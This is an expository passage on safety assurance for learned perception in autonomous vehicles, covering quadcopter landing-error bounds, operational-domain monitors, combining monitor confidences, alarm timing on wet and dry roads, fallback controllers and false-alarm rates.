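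Sun and colleagues prove a bound on the probability of a miss, where the true position falls outside the ellipsoid. The bound adds the term (12/α) · L · √(p/N) to the training loss, where p is the number of network parameters, N is the number of samples, α is a setting of the loss and L is a limit on how fast the output changes with the parameters. With roughly 11,000 parameters and 5,000 samples, this term is about 18 L/α. It falls below 1 only if L/α is below about 0.06, so the bound is probably uninformative for this network, and the evidence about its miss rate comes from the tests.

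In those tests, the ellipsoid missed the pad in 0.19 per cent of measurements. This figure doesn't fit the stated test size of about 300, because a single miss in 300 would be 0.33 per cent. One miss in about 530 would fit, and the true rate could then be as high as 0.9 per cent.

Most of the perception error came from a time lag between the camera and the motion capture system. Increasing the camera's buffer makes the lag longer:

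| Buffer size | 1 (as in training) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses | 0.19% | 0.93% | 2.05% | 4.07% | 11.05% |

Sun and colleagues take the rise as a sign that the ellipsoids are tight. The rise is also an example of distribution shift. The lag isn't an input to the network, so the ellipsoids can't grow to allow for it.

To land, the quadcopter must switch off its motors inside a box 10 centimetres wide, 10 long and 5 high. It takes a picture and computes the ellipsoid. If the ellipsoid is small enough to fit in the box, the quadcopter flies to a point directly above the ellipsoid's centre, level with the ellipsoid's top, and switches off its motors. That point is inside the box as long as the pad is in the ellipsoid. If the ellipsoid is too large, the quadcopter flies towards it, stops at its surface to avoid hitting the pad, and measures again.

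The system landed safely in all ten trials. With a tiny fixed ellipsoid, which made it accept every first measurement, it failed in nine of ten. Ten successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent, but the difference between the two versions is far too large to be due to chance.

The overall miss rate of 0.19 per cent may not apply to landings, because the quadcopter only lands when the ellipsoid is small. If misses are more common among small ellipsoids, the risk at landing is higher. The procedure could also go on forever, because a new measurement isn't necessarily better than the last.

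### Recognizing the operational design domain

A preimage is reliable only while the conditions stay in the set E for which the contract conforms. A monitor for the operational design domain checks whether they do. In *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) generate such monitors with the testing tool VerifAI and apply them to an aviation example.

The engineer first describes the environment in Scenic, a language for specifying random scenes, including details such as the positions of other vehicles. Mitra and colleagues explain that the simulator has access to every detail of a scene but the vehicle doesn't, so the algorithm learns a monitor that uses only variables the vehicle can observe. The monitor predicts whether the vehicle is in the domain or about to leave it. They report that this has worked on driving and avionics systems, including automated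 taxiing and landing.

The choice of observable variables limits what a monitor can achieve. In the landing study by Li and colleagues, glare made landings fail when the ambient light was near its nominal level and the sun was at certain angles to the runway. A monitor that measures only the light level must either accept the glare or reject all nominal light. Adding the sun's angle, which an onboard computer can calculate from the time and the runway's heading, lets the monitor reject only the conditions that cause glare. A dirty lens is harder to handle because there may be no observable variable for it.

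A learned monitor also makes mistakes. Suppose an algorithm chooses from a million possible decision trees and finds one that classifies 10,000 independent simulated cases correctly. Standard learning theory then gives 95 per cent confidence that the tree is wrong in at most ln(1,000,000 / 0.05) / 10,000 = 0.17 per cent of new cases. This bound applies only to cases drawn from the same Scenic program, so it doesn't cover weather that the engineer left out of the program.

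### Combining several monitors

A proof may rest on several assumptions, each with its own monitor. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) combines the monitors' outputs into one estimate of the probability that the proof applies. Each monitor returns a confidence between 0 and 1, which should be calibrated, meaning that when it returns 0.8, for example, the assumption holds 80 per cent of the time.

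If safety needs both of two assumptions to hold, the simplest way to combine the confidences is to multiply them, so two confidences of 0.9 give 0.81. This is exact if the monitors are perfectly calibrated and the assumptions are independent. If the assumptions always fail together, both hold 90 per cent of the time, which is more than the product, but if they never fail together, both hold only 80 per cent of the time. Ruchkin and colleagues say the reverse, that independence is a conservative assumption unless violations share a cause. Their warning about shared causes fits redundant sensors, where one working sensor is enough and assuming independence gives too much confidence, as in the earlier heavy-rain example.

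Errors in the individual monitors also lower the guaranteed probability. Ruchkin and colleagues prove that, under their independence conditions, if each monitor is off by at most e and the product of the monitors' confidences is x, the true probability is at least (x − e)². With e = 0.05, a product of 0.9 guarantees a probability of only 0.72.

They tested the method on two simulated systems, neither of which uses a camera. In the first, an underpowered car must climb a hill within 110 steps. In the second, an underwater vehicle must stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline for the next 30 seconds, and a fin sometimes sticks. One monitor estimates whether the vehicle's state is in the region where the proof holds, and the other checks whether recent measurements fit the equations of motion. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen safe moment gets higher confidence than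 a randomly chosen unsafe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Monitor | Car on the hill | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| State monitor alone | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Motion monitor alone | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Product | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Bayesian combination | 0.76 | 0.92 |

Combining the monitors helps in both cases. The last two methods need data in which both monitors ran together, while the product lets separate teams build and calibrate the monitors. But even at 0.82, nearly one pair of moments in five is in the wrong order. For the car on the hill, tuning the monitors to be more cautious made the motion monitor more cautious on average but less so in its most confident predictions, where caution mattered most. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore suggest using the combined confidence as an early warning rather than to make the final decision about safety.

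### An alarm before the last safe moment

An alarm supports a safety proof only if it leaves enough time to act. Suppose a car is travelling at v = 20 metres per second when a stationary obstacle comes into view 60 metres ahead, and the network misses it. If the brakes start to work t seconds after the alarm and slow the car by a metres per second every second, the car needs

vt + v²/2a

metres to stop. The table assumes t = 0.3 seconds.

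| Road | Braking, a (m/s²) | Distance needed after the alarm | Time left to raise the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 8 | 6 + 25 = 31 m | 29 m, or 1.45 s |
| Wet | 5 | 6 + 40 = 46 m | 14 m, or 0.7 s |

Suppose the monitor needs one second of images to confirm a failure. It detects the failure correctly on both roads, but the alarm comes in time to avoid a collision only on the dry road. On the wet road, the alarm comes when the obstacle is 40 metres away, and the car hits it at nearly 8 metres per second.

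The designer could use a faster monitor, but slowing down also works. At 18.8 metres per second on the wet road, the car covers 24.4 metres before the brakes take effect and 35.3 metres while braking, so it just stops in time. A proof should therefore include the monitor's delay in the equations on the controller side and limit the speed accordingly. The delay also includes computing time. The quadcopter's network needs only about 3 milliseconds, but as Ferreira and colleagues point out, some methods run several networks, or one network several times, for each image.

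*Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees* (Cluitmans, 2025), a bachelor's thesis based on the approach of Torfah's group, studies monitors that predict violations, because reacting once a violation is detected is often too late. Predicting further ahead gives the vehicle more time to react, but the prediction is usually less certain.

### A fallback that works without good vision

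After the alarm, the vehicle must respond safely without using the estimates that are no longer considered reliable. A common design switches from a complex controller to a simpler one that engineers can verify. Ferreira and colleagues point out that this is hard when perception is the problem, because few simple controllers work without learned vision. Many systems therefore hand control to a human or brake hard. A handover is dangerous if the situation needs a fast reaction, and emergency braking may be dangerous on a motorway.

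A taxiing aircraft is an easier case because it can stop. Suppose it is moving at 5 m/s, takes one second to react and then brakes at 2 m/s². It travels 5 + 6.25 = 11.25 metres in a straight line before it stops. If it is heading away from the centre line at an angle of θ degrees, it moves 11.25 · sin θ metres sideways. To stay within 8 metres of the line, it must start no more than 8 − 11.25 · sin θ metres from it, which is 6.0 metres at 10 degrees and 1.5 metres at 35 degrees.

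These positions and headings form a region from which the aircraft can stop safely without a camera. The monitor can't observe the true state, so it checks whether any state in the preimage M⁻¹(ŝ) could leave the region before the next image, and stops the aircraft if so. This rule keeps the aircraft on the taxiway if the observer conforms and the aircraft starts inside the region. Otherwise, if the observer doesn't conform, the preimage may not contain the true state, and the monitor may never stop the aircraft. The only protection is then a second sensor or a monitor of the conditions, and each of these can miss failures too.

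### How many false alarms a vehicle can afford

A monitor that stops the vehicle at every image is safe but useless, so Ferreira and colleagues list high availability among the requirements for a monitor, along with preventing dangerous states and running within the vehicle's computing limits. One measure they describe is how many bad inputs a detector finds when it wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the good ones. With a camera that takes ten images per second, that rate means 1,800 false alarms an hour. They also mention that several published detectors did poorly in one of their earlier comparisons, despite good results in the original papers.

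One way to reduce false alarms is to wait for five alarms in a row. If false alarms occur independently in 5 per cent of images, this cuts them to about one in 90 hours. But if a false alarm continues into the next image with probability 0.9, like the persistent errors described earlier, about 118 runs of five or more occur every hour. Waiting for the fifth alarm also takes 0.4 seconds after the first. During that time, the car on the wet road travels 8 of the 14 metres it had to spare.
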